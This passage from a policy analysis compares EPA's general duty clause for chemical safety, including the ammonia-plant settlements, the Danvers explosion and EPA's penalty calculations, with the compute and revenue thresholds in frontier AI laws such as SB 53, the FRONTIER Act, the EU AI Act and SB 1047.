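Some evidence suggests that problems continued. In August 2023 David Cash, who then ran EPA's New England office, said that "despite EPA's efforts" its inspectors still saw many troubling violations, in particular a failure to identify common hazards. EPA was announcing penalties for three plants in Maine at the time, and all three had at least one ammonia system big enough to fall under the RMP rules (EPA 2023). Inspectors also don't choose plants at random. His remark is a reason to doubt how far the training reached, but it is weak evidence about small sites in particular.

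### What the settlements cost

Alongside the letters, EPA inspected plants and brought ordinary penalty cases. In July 2019 it announced a settlement with Londonderry Freezer Warehouse in New Hampshire, which had less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia. EPA alleged that the warehouse had inadequate alarms and ventilation, rusted valves, and emergency controls that were hard to reach. Later that month, EPA (2019) announced settlements with four more companies. Three were over the general duty, including those with City Line Distributors, a food distributor with an ammonia system, and Splash Products, which makes windshield wiper fluid from methanol. EPA (2023) later settled with Maritime International, a cold-storage firm in New Bedford, Massachusetts.

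| Company | Announced | Earlier release | Penalty | Other spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Londonderry Freezer Warehouse, New Hampshire | EPA, July 2019 | None reported | $78,200 | Over $215,000 on compliance |
| City Line Distributors, Connecticut | EPA, July 2019 | None reported | $40,600 | Over $100,000 on compliance |
| Splash Products, Massachusetts | EPA, July 2019 | 7,000 gallons of methanol, 2016 | $197,075 | About $173,400 on compliance |
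| Maritime International, Massachusetts and Connecticut | EPA, March 2023 | 3,200 pounds of ammonia, 2018 | Over $195,000 | About $163,000 on safety projects |
| Jasper Wyman & Son, Maine | EPA, August 2023 | None reported | $73,490 | About $65,000 on training and equipment for local responders |

Some of these penalties also covered other charges. Jasper Wyman, a blueberry processor, had RMP violations as well as a general duty violation for one system under 10,000 pounds, and Splash and Maritime had failed to report their chemicals properly. Even so, the two companies in the table that had already had a release paid far more than the other three. At Londonderry and City Line, the safety work cost more than twice the penalty, so an owner who puts off such work for long enough may save more than the eventual penalty.

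In June 2024 EPA settled with Atlantic Fish, a seafood processor in Gloucester, Massachusetts, whose plant is near hundreds of homes and an elementary school (EPA 2024). According to EPA, the company had departed from many industry standards. The refrigeration institute's Standard 2 is a main benchmark for ammonia refrigeration systems. The company agreed to pay a $25,000 penalty and to spend an estimated $129,000 on equipment that would eliminate a common source of leaks and on response gear for the fire department.

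A general duty is unusually easy to apply to ammonia refrigeration, because the plants use one familiar chemical in similar equipment and can follow the same published codes. Most businesses that the clause covers have less in common with each other.

### The explosion in Danvers

CAI, an ink manufacturer, and Arnel, a paint maker, shared a 12,000-square-foot building in the Danversport neighborhood of Danvers, 20 miles north of Boston. On November 21, 2006, CAI's workers put more than 2,000 gallons of heptane and alcohol into an unsealed mixing tank and opened a steam valve to heat the mixture. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded in *Confined Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2008) that someone had most likely left the valve open overnight. CAI's workers switched off the ventilation fans at the end of each day, partly because neighbors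 had complained about the noise, according to Claims Journal. Flammable vapor filled the building, and at 2:46 a.m. something ignited it.

The explosion and fire destroyed the building, damaged 24 homes and six businesses beyond repair, and broke windows up to two miles away. Claims Journal put the total number of damaged homes and businesses at 270. At least ten residents needed hospital treatment, and the fire department evacuated more than 300 people. Nobody died, which was lucky given the number of houses nearby. Seventeen months later, the owners of six homes still could not move back in.

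#### Which rules applied

OSHA's process safety standard covers 10,000 pounds or more of flammable liquid in one location, and the mixture in that single CAI tank exceeded the threshold. CAI's managers told investigators they did not know about the standard. Arnel, in the same building, held less than the threshold and was exempt. Neither company had to prepare a risk management plan (RMP) for EPA, apparently because their solvents were not on its list. In a letter about EPA's plan to cut back the RMP rules, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) pointed out that OSHA's and EPA's rules both apply at some sites, only one applies at others, and neither applies at the rest.

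OSHA's separate standard for flammable liquids also applied. It required enough ventilation to keep vapor below a quarter of the concentration at which it can burn, but CAI's practice of turning off the fans prevented this. The board thought that the required ventilation would probably have prevented the explosion or made it less severe. It also thought that the hazard review the process safety standard required CAI to do would probably have shown that the tanks needed automatic temperature controls.

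Local rules were no more effective. Massachusetts required a license to store flammable materials on a site. Danvers issued this license in 1944 for 250 gallons, and the registered amount later grew to 11,500 gallons, largely through updates to an annual form. The companies also kept more than 50,000 pounds of nitrocellulose, a flammable solid, without the license that state rules required above 100 pounds. The fire department had last inspected the plant in 2002 and had not noticed the missing permits, and OSHA had never inspected it. After the explosion, CAI protested that it had never received notice of any code violation, which may well have been true given how few inspections there had been.

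Danvers is therefore a poor example of a threshold set too high, at least for CAI. A detailed federal rule covered its tank but had no effect, because the managers had never heard of it and no inspector had visited to tell them. The general duty had applied for 16 years, also without effect. A letter like the ones EPA later sent to ammonia plants might have helped, since the first cause on the board's list was that CAI had never done a hazard review. But EPA could identify ammonia refrigeration plants as a group and train their contractors, while an ink maker that heats mixed solvents in a shared building is much harder to find.

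The industry codes for flammable liquids were also less useful than those for ammonia. The National Fire Protection Association's code allowed companies to heat flammable liquids indoors in unsealed containers if the ventilation was adequate, and it did not specify an automatic shutdown if the process overheated. The board asked the association to prohibit such heating above the temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapor to ignite. A company that followed the existing code and kept its fans running would have been safer than CAI, but its safety could still have depended on one worker remembering to close a valve.

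### Who paid for Danvers

In 2007 OSHA cited CAI and Arnel for 23 serious violations and proposed fines of $18,000 for CAI and $14,100 for Arnel, a total of $32,100. An OSHA spokesman said the fines were relatively low because the companies were small and had no earlier citations. But OSHA had never inspected the plant, so the lack of citations was very weak evidence of safety.

EPA's claims took much longer, with the agency announcing a $100,000 penalty for CAI nearly five years after the explosion in *Settlement Will Pay Clean Air Act Penalties* (2011). EPA alleged that CAI had breached the general duty by, among other things, failing to identify the hazard of mixing ink overnight without ventilation, and by having no vapor alarms or automatic shut-off valves. The fire association's code didn't require the shut-off valves, so that allegation would have been harder to prove than the one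 about ventilation. As with American Acryl's toluene, the case settled, so no court decided whether the solvents were extremely hazardous substances. The $100,000 also settled a claim that CAI had not answered EPA's request for information.

The cleanup had cost EPA $2.7 million. CAI and the property's owners agreed to pay a projected $1.3 million, mostly toward that bill, but this figure included proceeds from selling the site and assumed it would sell for its appraised value. That left at least $1.4 million of the cleanup cost uncovered. A separate settlement with Arnel may have covered some of this, but EPA based the amounts in both settlements on proof that the companies and owners had little money. None of this money compensated the neighbors. Six property owners had still not settled with their own insurers when the board published its report.

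An accident can easily do more damage than a small firm is worth, and a law that relies on payment afterward cannot recover the difference. The same would be true of a small AI developer without insurance. This is an argument for enforcing the general duty before an accident. CAI could not pay for the cleanup, but a company that can run an ink plant can presumably afford a hazard review that covers a steam valve being left open.

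### How EPA calculates a penalty

Ten months after the Danvers settlement, EPA combined its penalty rules for the general duty and the RMP program in EPA's *Combined Enforcement Policy for Clean Air Act Sections 112(r)(1), 112(r)(7)* (2012). The policy guides EPA's staff when they propose or settle civil penalties, but does not bind them. In simplified form, the calculation is:

Penalty = economic benefit + seriousness + duration + size of violator ± adjustments

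The economic benefit is what the company gained by not complying. If it installs an alarm three years late, it has had the use of that money for three years and avoided maintenance costs over the same period. EPA tries to recover both gains so that companies don't save money by breaking the law.

For seriousness, EPA treats each of the clause's three duties as a separate violation, and a single duty can produce several. Staff rate how far the company departed from the duty and how much harm could have resulted, which depends partly on who lives nearby. They then choose a figure from this table:

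| Departure from the duty | Minor potential for harm | Moderate potential for harm | Major potential for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $20,000–25,000 | $25,000–30,000 | $30,000–37,500 |
| Moderate | $5,000–10,000 | $10,000–15,000 | $15,000–20,000 |
| Minor | $500–1,000 | $1,000–3,000 | $3,000–5,000 |

These are 2012 amounts, and EPA has to adjust its penalties for inflation. The policy's table for RMP violations has the same figures, so breaching the general duty costs as much as breaching a detailed rule. But a site above the threshold has many more requirements it can violate, so its total penalty can be larger.

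Duration adds $750 for each month of the first year, $1,500 a month in the second, $2,250 in the third and $3,000 after that. The size component depends on net worth, and adds nothing for a company worth less than $1 million and $70,000 for one worth $100 million. EPA can then raise the penalty by up to 25% if the company was especially culpable and by up to 50% if it had violated the section before. It can cut the penalty by up to 30% if the company cooperates and fixes the problem quickly.

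Suppose a small warehouse worth less than $1 million breaches all three duties, and each breach is moderate but has major potential for harm. At $15,000 per breach, the penalty for seriousness is $45,000. If the violations lasted 30 months, the penalty for duration adds $40,500, for a total of $85,500. The full discount for good faith would reduce this to $59,850, and EPA would then add the economic benefit. The result is within the range of the New England settlements.

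After an accident, EPA can also multiply the seriousness figure according to a list of points for the consequences. By a rough count, Danvers would have earned at least 12 points:

- 3 for an explosion with debris and a shock wave beyond the site
- 3 for more than $750,000 of damage to other people's property
- 3 for an evacuation that lasted two days or more
- 1 for evacuating more than 100 people
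- at least 2 for the injuries

A score of 11 to 20 multiplies the seriousness figure by 2.1 to 3, and other items on the list could have raised the score.

For a company like CAI, the multiplier might have made no difference. EPA generally does not collect more than a violator can afford, however much damage it caused, although the company has to prove with tax returns and accounts that it can't pay more. EPA reserves the right to seek more, even if that bankrupts the company, when the violations are egregious or the company refuses to pay. The owner of a small firm may therefore face a smaller fine after a disaster than the formula suggests. Most firms can pay the penalty for a missing hazard review in full, so the threat of that penalty is more believable.

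### Why neighbors cannot enforce the duty

The clause itself bars private suits, providing that section 304 of the Act, the citizen-suit provision, "shall not be available to any person" for its purposes. In EPA's view, this also prevents state and local agencies from enforcing the clause under the Act, because section 304 is the only federal power they could use. Danversport residents therefore could not have sued under the clause to make CAI turn its fans back on, even if they had known about the tank.

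Environmental groups have tried to use air permits to get around the bar on citizen suits. Under Title V of the Clean Air Act, large sources of air pollution need an operating permit that lists all the "applicable requirements" for the site. Citizens can sue to enforce a permit's terms, so if the general duty were an applicable requirement, they could in effect sue over it.

The Environmental Integrity Project and several other groups made this argument in a petition dated April 14, 2020, about Hazlehurst Wood Pellets, a Georgia mill whose wood dust can explode. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's commentary, *Environmental Organizations Petition EPA to Expand Enforcement* (2021), dust had already caused flash fires there. The mill was not subject to the RMP rules. The groups wanted its permit to name the general duty, require a written analysis of the dust hazard, set specific standards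 for design and operation, and require records showing whether the mill complied. These terms would have turned the general duty into detailed rules for one site.

EPA's *Order Denying a Petition for Objection to Permit* (2021), issued on December 31, 2020, held that the general duty is not an applicable requirement, because otherwise citizens could use a permit to enforce what Congress had said they could not enforce. EPA rejected a similar petition about an Owens-Brockway glass plant in May 2021, under the Biden administration, which Jenner & Block had thought might be more receptive. EPA's *Clarifying the Scope of "Applicable Requirements" Under State Operating Permit Programs* (2024) proposed to write the exclusion into the agency's regulations.

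The legal argument is hard to answer because Congress created the general duty and the permit program in the same 1990 law, and it is unlikely to have barred citizen suits in one part only to allow them through another. EPA's practical arguments are more mixed. States would have had to reopen thousands of permits to add a duty they could not enforce. EPA also argued that the duty changes as a company learns about new hazards, so permit terms would need constant updating, and that a company might claim it owed nothing beyond those terms. But the RMP rules exist alongside the general duty without replacing it, and states could presumably have specified in the permits that the terms were a minimum.

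The bar leaves enforcement entirely to EPA, but it protects small firms from lawsuits over a vaguely worded duty. Those lawsuits might be expensive even for firms that had done nothing wrong.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

EPA has continued to apply the clause under the second Trump administration. On August 19, 2025, it announced a settlement with the California Ammonia Company, which stores and distributes ammonia in Stockton, over violations of both the RMP rules and the general duty. The company agreed to pay $460,465, according to ChemAnalyst's *EPA Fines Stockton Ammonia Facility for Safety Violations, Mandates Corrective Action*. In January 2026, EPA announced a $138,506 penalty under the general duty for Smithfield Packaged Meats in Springfield, Massachusetts, over its handling of ammonia (EPA, 2026).

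The same month, Insurance Journal reported a $1.1 million settlement with Home Market Foods, also in Massachusetts, with a penalty eight times Smithfield's. An ammonia release at the company's Norwood plant in December 2022 had killed one contractor and badly injured another. EPA alleged violations of the Clean Air Act's chemical safety requirements at that plant and at a warehouse in Norton.

Overall, EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal year 2025, the most in nine years (Bogardus 2026, *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden*). That fiscal year began in October 2024, under President Biden, and former officials told Bogardus that the Biden administration deserved the credit. EDGI, a research network that monitors federal environmental policy, found that 71% of the cases EPA both began and settled in the first year of President Trump's second term carried no penalty, and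 that EPA carried out fewer inspections than under Biden.

These figures cover all the laws that EPA enforces, so they are only indirect evidence about enforcement of the general duty. Cases that begin and end within a year are also likely to be minor. Still, 71% is far from the standard in the 2012 policy, under which staff should seek a penalty for chemical accident violations "in all but rare instances".

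EPA has also moved away from the courts. EDGI's *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, an annotated version of the agency's announcement, described an almost exclusive reliance on administrative cases, which EPA handles itself. National Law Review found that the government had scaled back civil cases in federal court, while EPA resolved 198 administrative actions in the third quarter of 2025, up from 179 in the second. The shift probably matters less for the general duty than for other laws, because EPA already settled most general duty cases administratively, but it makes a federal court ruling on what the clause requires even less likely.

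The fall in inspections is more worrying because a small plant files no risk management plan. Unless EPA visits or writes to the plant, the agency may learn of a violation only when something leaks. The fall will also take time to affect the number of settlements. EPA inspected the Stockton site in March 2022 and settled more than three years later. At that pace, the inspections EPA did not carry out in 2025 would not reduce settlements until about 2028.

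## Frontier AI laws and the developers they leave out

The general duty applies to a small ammonia plant even if its owner never meets an EPA inspector. The frontier AI laws have no such clause, so developers below their thresholds are subject mainly to negligence law and other general rules.

### Five laws and their thresholds

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass a frontier AI law, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal law, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

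| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report serious safety incidents and publish a report on each new model; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same compute and revenue figures | Similar to California's, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
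| Illinois, SB 315 | Same compute and revenue figures | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks due from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of models that the European Commission designates | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties in force since August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026 |
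| FRONTIER Act | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers based on revenue and spending | Incident and model reports; then a framework and audits; then checks by a licensed verifier | A bill in a House committee |

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws bind any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

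A safety framework explains how a developer tests its models for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run the model). The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The Illinois law covers similar incidents, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

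The state laws regulate mostly by disclosure. A developer must publish a framework and follow it, but it writes the framework itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That fairly describes the state laws, but it is too sweeping if it includes Europe, where providers have to reduce systemic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the annual audit as the main requirement Illinois adds to those in the other two state laws. Large AI developers in the United States therefore have much lighter safety obligations than an ammonia plant in Program 3, and a small developer exempt from the state laws avoids less than a plant exempt from Program 3 does. A general duty to operate safely would,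 oddly, impose stricter substantive requirements on small developers than the state laws impose on large ones.

The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it passed, it would override much of the three state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names all three as targets of a clause that would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Because the summary refers to "AI developers", not only to those the bill covers, a state might be unable to demand incident reports even from developers that the federal law left out, unless the final wording were narrower. States could still apply laws that are not specific to AI.

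### Three ways to fall below the line

The states' revenue test leaves out labs funded by investors rather than sales. The AI lab Safe Superintelligence had no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. A lab like that could afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. California would then require it to report safety incidents, but not to have a safety framework. The lab would also have to publish a report when it released the model, but not if it kept the model for its own use.

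A developer that uses less compute falls outside the state laws altogether, regardless of its revenue or what its model can do. Europe's lower threshold covers some of these models. Providers of smaller general-purpose models in Europe also have some duties, but these mostly concern documentation and copyright.

Developers that build on other people's models are the hardest to classify. Many companies take a model whose weights are public and fine-tune it, or train it a little further, for their own purposes. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute of the original training run together with any later modification. Suppose a small firm takes an open model that used 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with a millionth of that. The total is above the threshold, but it is unclear whether the firm has "trained" a frontier model. If it has, a startup that spent a few thousand dollars on computing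 must file the same reports as a major lab. Otherwise, a firm could strip the safeguards out of a very capable model without having to report anything. The bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to define when a modification is substantial, which may settle some of these cases.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are clearer. A firm that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. But removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so the guidelines give certainty to the few businesses doing something dangerous as well as to ordinary ones.

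In distillation, a developer trains a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention distillation, and on a plain reading the stronger model's compute does not count toward the new model's total. A company that builds an agent by connecting someone else's model to software tools doesn't train a model, so none of the compute thresholds apply to it.

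### What the FRONTIER Act's tiers change

The federal bill has three tiers, and developers in the higher ones also owe everything required of those below.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
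| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organization to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

Fifty million dollars over three years averages about $17 million a year, roughly a thirtieth of the revenue that makes a developer "large" in California. A lab that has raised billions and just begun making sales would soon pass the $50 million threshold. The bill also counts affiliates' revenue and spending, so a parent company can't avoid the higher tiers by putting its AI work in a subsidiary.

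But a developer has to pass both tests. A lab that spends $5 billion on AI and earns nothing stays in the lowest tier, as it would under the state laws, so the bill only narrows the revenue gap. The spending test also creates a small gap, because a firm with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $900 million on AI over three years would count as large under California's law but not under the federal bill.

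The gap matters because it affects how the government would learn about danger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model, including one used only internally, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. In the top tier, the licensed assessor would have to refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A large developer would have to submit summaries of the risks from its internal models, normally every three months. For a lab with no revenue, the Secretary would get reports of incidents that had already happened and whatever members of the public chose to send in.

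None of the tiers applies to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The emergency power does not either, because it covers only frontier models.

### Capable models under 10^26 operations

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he also wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user quotes the further detail that many of the models used "considerably less" and reports that the figures include the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26.

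Anthropic is presumably still a large frontier developer, because one model above the compute threshold is enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's framework has to cover each of its *frontier models*, and its model reports and incident reports also concern frontier models. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities or its developer's size. Anthropic could voluntarily apply its framework to such a model, but the bill would not require it to.

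The same figures imply that a smaller company could build a model near the frontier without having any obligations under these laws. But it would need to match Anthropic's methods, which are largely secret, and 10^26 operations still cost far more than most startups can raise. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore better evidence that the threshold misses capable models than that small developers are already building them.

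*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes an early version of the problem. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though Ball and Ramakrishnan thought its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. These models also do better when they have more time to think, which uses compute after training that a training threshold doesn't count.

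Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This is consistent with Kaplan, because the number of models above that threshold can grow while good ones continue to appear below it. But the projections may be too high if the analysts relied on outside estimates of compute and those estimates have been too high.

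### A worked example of rising efficiency

Ten thousand pounds of ammonia is as dangerous now as it was in 1994, when OSHA defended its threshold, but 10^26 operations can train a more capable model each year because researchers find more efficient training methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They used the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put every model on a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same training recipe at different sizes, so the differences in capability show what extra compute alone achieves. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Among the leading models, better methods added a further 0.297 points a year at constant compute. Dividing the second figure by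 the first gives the yearly saving:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Reaching a given level of capability therefore takes about a sixth as much compute each year as the year before. If it takes C₀ operations today, it will take C₀ / 6^t after t years.

A dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into hardened computer networks, might first appear in a model trained with 3.6 × 10^26 operations, comfortably above the American threshold. The table shows how much compute would be needed to reach the same capability later, at the central estimate and at both ends of the range that Ho and colleagues found.

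| Yearly efficiency gain | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1×) | 3.6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Central estimate (6×) | 3.6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Highest estimate (50×) | 3.6 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The first developer to reach the capability needed a frontier-scale budget. At the central estimate, a second developer could reproduce it below the American compute threshold within a year. After two years, it could do so right at the European threshold, with a thirty-sixth of the first developer's compute.

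The range is very wide. The central figures for the three Llama families were 4, 5 and 20, and Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the highest but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may be wrong. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a startup working with 10^22 operations would gain less than the table implies. This matters less just below the threshold, since a run of 6 × 10^25 operations is still enormous.

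The formula also assumes that every developer has the latest methods. A lab that keeps its best methods secret delays its smaller rivals, perhaps by a year or more. Distillation speeds developers up by letting them learn from a stronger model without repeating its training, but Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of this estimate. So the table is a rough guide to how long a compute threshold stays useful, not a forecast for any one company.

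### The case for leaving small developers out

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan think lawmakers should stop using compute as a trigger for regulation, but their alternative would leave out small developers more completely. They propose entity-based regulation, which would cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or compute each year. Banks and insurers work under such rules because their risky products change too quickly for a law to describe each one.

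Part of their argument is that training compute is hard to measure. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, and it is unclear whether that compute counts. It is also unclear how to count a training run that fails and restarts, or a model that keeps learning after its release. States could answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another. A company could also arrange its training to stay just under the threshold, as some firms do with chemicals. Companies could manipulate annual spending too, but auditors have more experience with accounts than with training runs.

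Their other main argument is that a fixed compute threshold could draw the government's attention away from the companies where new dangers are likely to appear first. By their count, five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. The government has few people who understand the technology, and they will have less time for those firms if the threshold gradually takes in hundreds of ordinary models. Smaller companies, meanwhile, would pay for compliance that might do little for safety. An independent audit is a minor expense for a firm with billions in revenue but could be a serious one for a firm with 20 employees.

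Ball and Ramakrishnan see gathering information as perhaps the chief task of regulation for now, since experts disagree about how dangerous these systems are. Concentrating on the largest developers makes sense for that purpose, but less so once a danger is well understood and cheap to reproduce. A spending threshold would cover o1-mini because OpenAI built it, but not an identical model from a small company. Even after regulators had learned about the danger from OpenAI, the small company would have no duty under the statute to address it.

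The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by contrast, is skeptical of thresholds based on general company features, such as headcount, because a small company can do dangerous work and a large one may do very little of it. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the work. The report considers training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but recommends against using it alone for most purposes. It advises lawmakers to combine compute with other evidence, such as a model's measured risks and how widely people use it.

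This criticism only partly applies to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, since spending on AI is more closely related to risk than headcount is. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, which is a sensible way to identify developers that can afford a framework but a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. Requiring developers to meet both thresholds also means fewer are fully regulated, when the report's concern was partly that compute would miss dangerous ones.

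### Repairing the threshold

Some of these gaps have fairly simple fixes. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that federal law should cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded lab with no revenue, which the FRONTIER Act's large tier misses. The lower compute threshold would probably cover many of the Claude models that Kaplan described. Small developers would remain exempt because they neither earn nor spend that much.

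New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes. That version also treated a model as a frontier model if a developer had spent more than $5 million on compute to distill it from one. This rule covers capabilities transferred from one model to another, but it is difficult to enforce when a developer denies having used another company's outputs.

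The threshold could also change. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure to reflect better algorithms or hardware. California's technology department must recommend updated definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review its thresholds at least every two years and consider algorithmic efficiency, but allows only increases. Increases would address Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about regulating hundreds of ordinary models, but would not bring in capable models that need less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 36 in the two years allowed between reviews.

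The EU can apply its systemic-risk rules directly to smaller models by designating them, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Designation is Europe's most distinctive way to cover models below its threshold. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, and it presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider.

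A designated developer knows that the rules apply to it, whereas the owner of a few drums of toluene could not be sure it was covered after the American Acryl ruling. But until the Commission designates a model, the developer has no duty under the systemic-risk rules to look for dangers, and the Commission can only designate a model it knows about. A popular product is easy to notice, but a model that a small firm uses internally or sells to a few customers is about as hard for the Commission to notice as the ink plant in Danvers was for OSHA.

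Another option is to measure what a model has learned. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs voluntarily adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit would not weaken as algorithms improve. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

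Anthropic suggested that the law may eventually need a threshold based on a model's capabilities. This would be the most direct fix, and it would cover a small developer with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it is practical yet, because experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to recognize them. Someone would also have to test a model to find out whether the law applies to its developer. Large labs already run such tests, but a small developer would have to start running them, or pay someone else to, even if its model turned out to be harmless.

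## SB 1047 and other duties of care for AI developers

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required some AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not cover smaller models. Developers of every size already owe a duty of care under negligence law, which has no compute threshold. But normally only people who have already been harmed can enforce that duty.

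### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A firm that fine-tuned one of these models would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but the dollar figures would have moved only with inflation. So even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold as training became more efficient, a developer that spent $90 million on computing would have stayed exempt.

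The broadest of SB 1047's statements of its duty of care required a developer to "take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks of causing or materially enabling "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model that had little human oversight and whose actions would be a serious crime if a person did them. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

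More specific duties applied at each stage:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. It also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol.
- Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm. It had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
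- Each year, the developer had to hire an outside auditor and send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model or putting it to use if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It didn't specify how large a risk was unreasonable. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how it compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models, whether the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers would have worked a little like a consensus standard, although it would have included only a handful of firms.

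Only the Attorney General could sue over a breach of these safety duties. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred, but could seek a civil penalty from a developer only if the violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, far more than OSHA or EPA can usually seek under a general duty clause.

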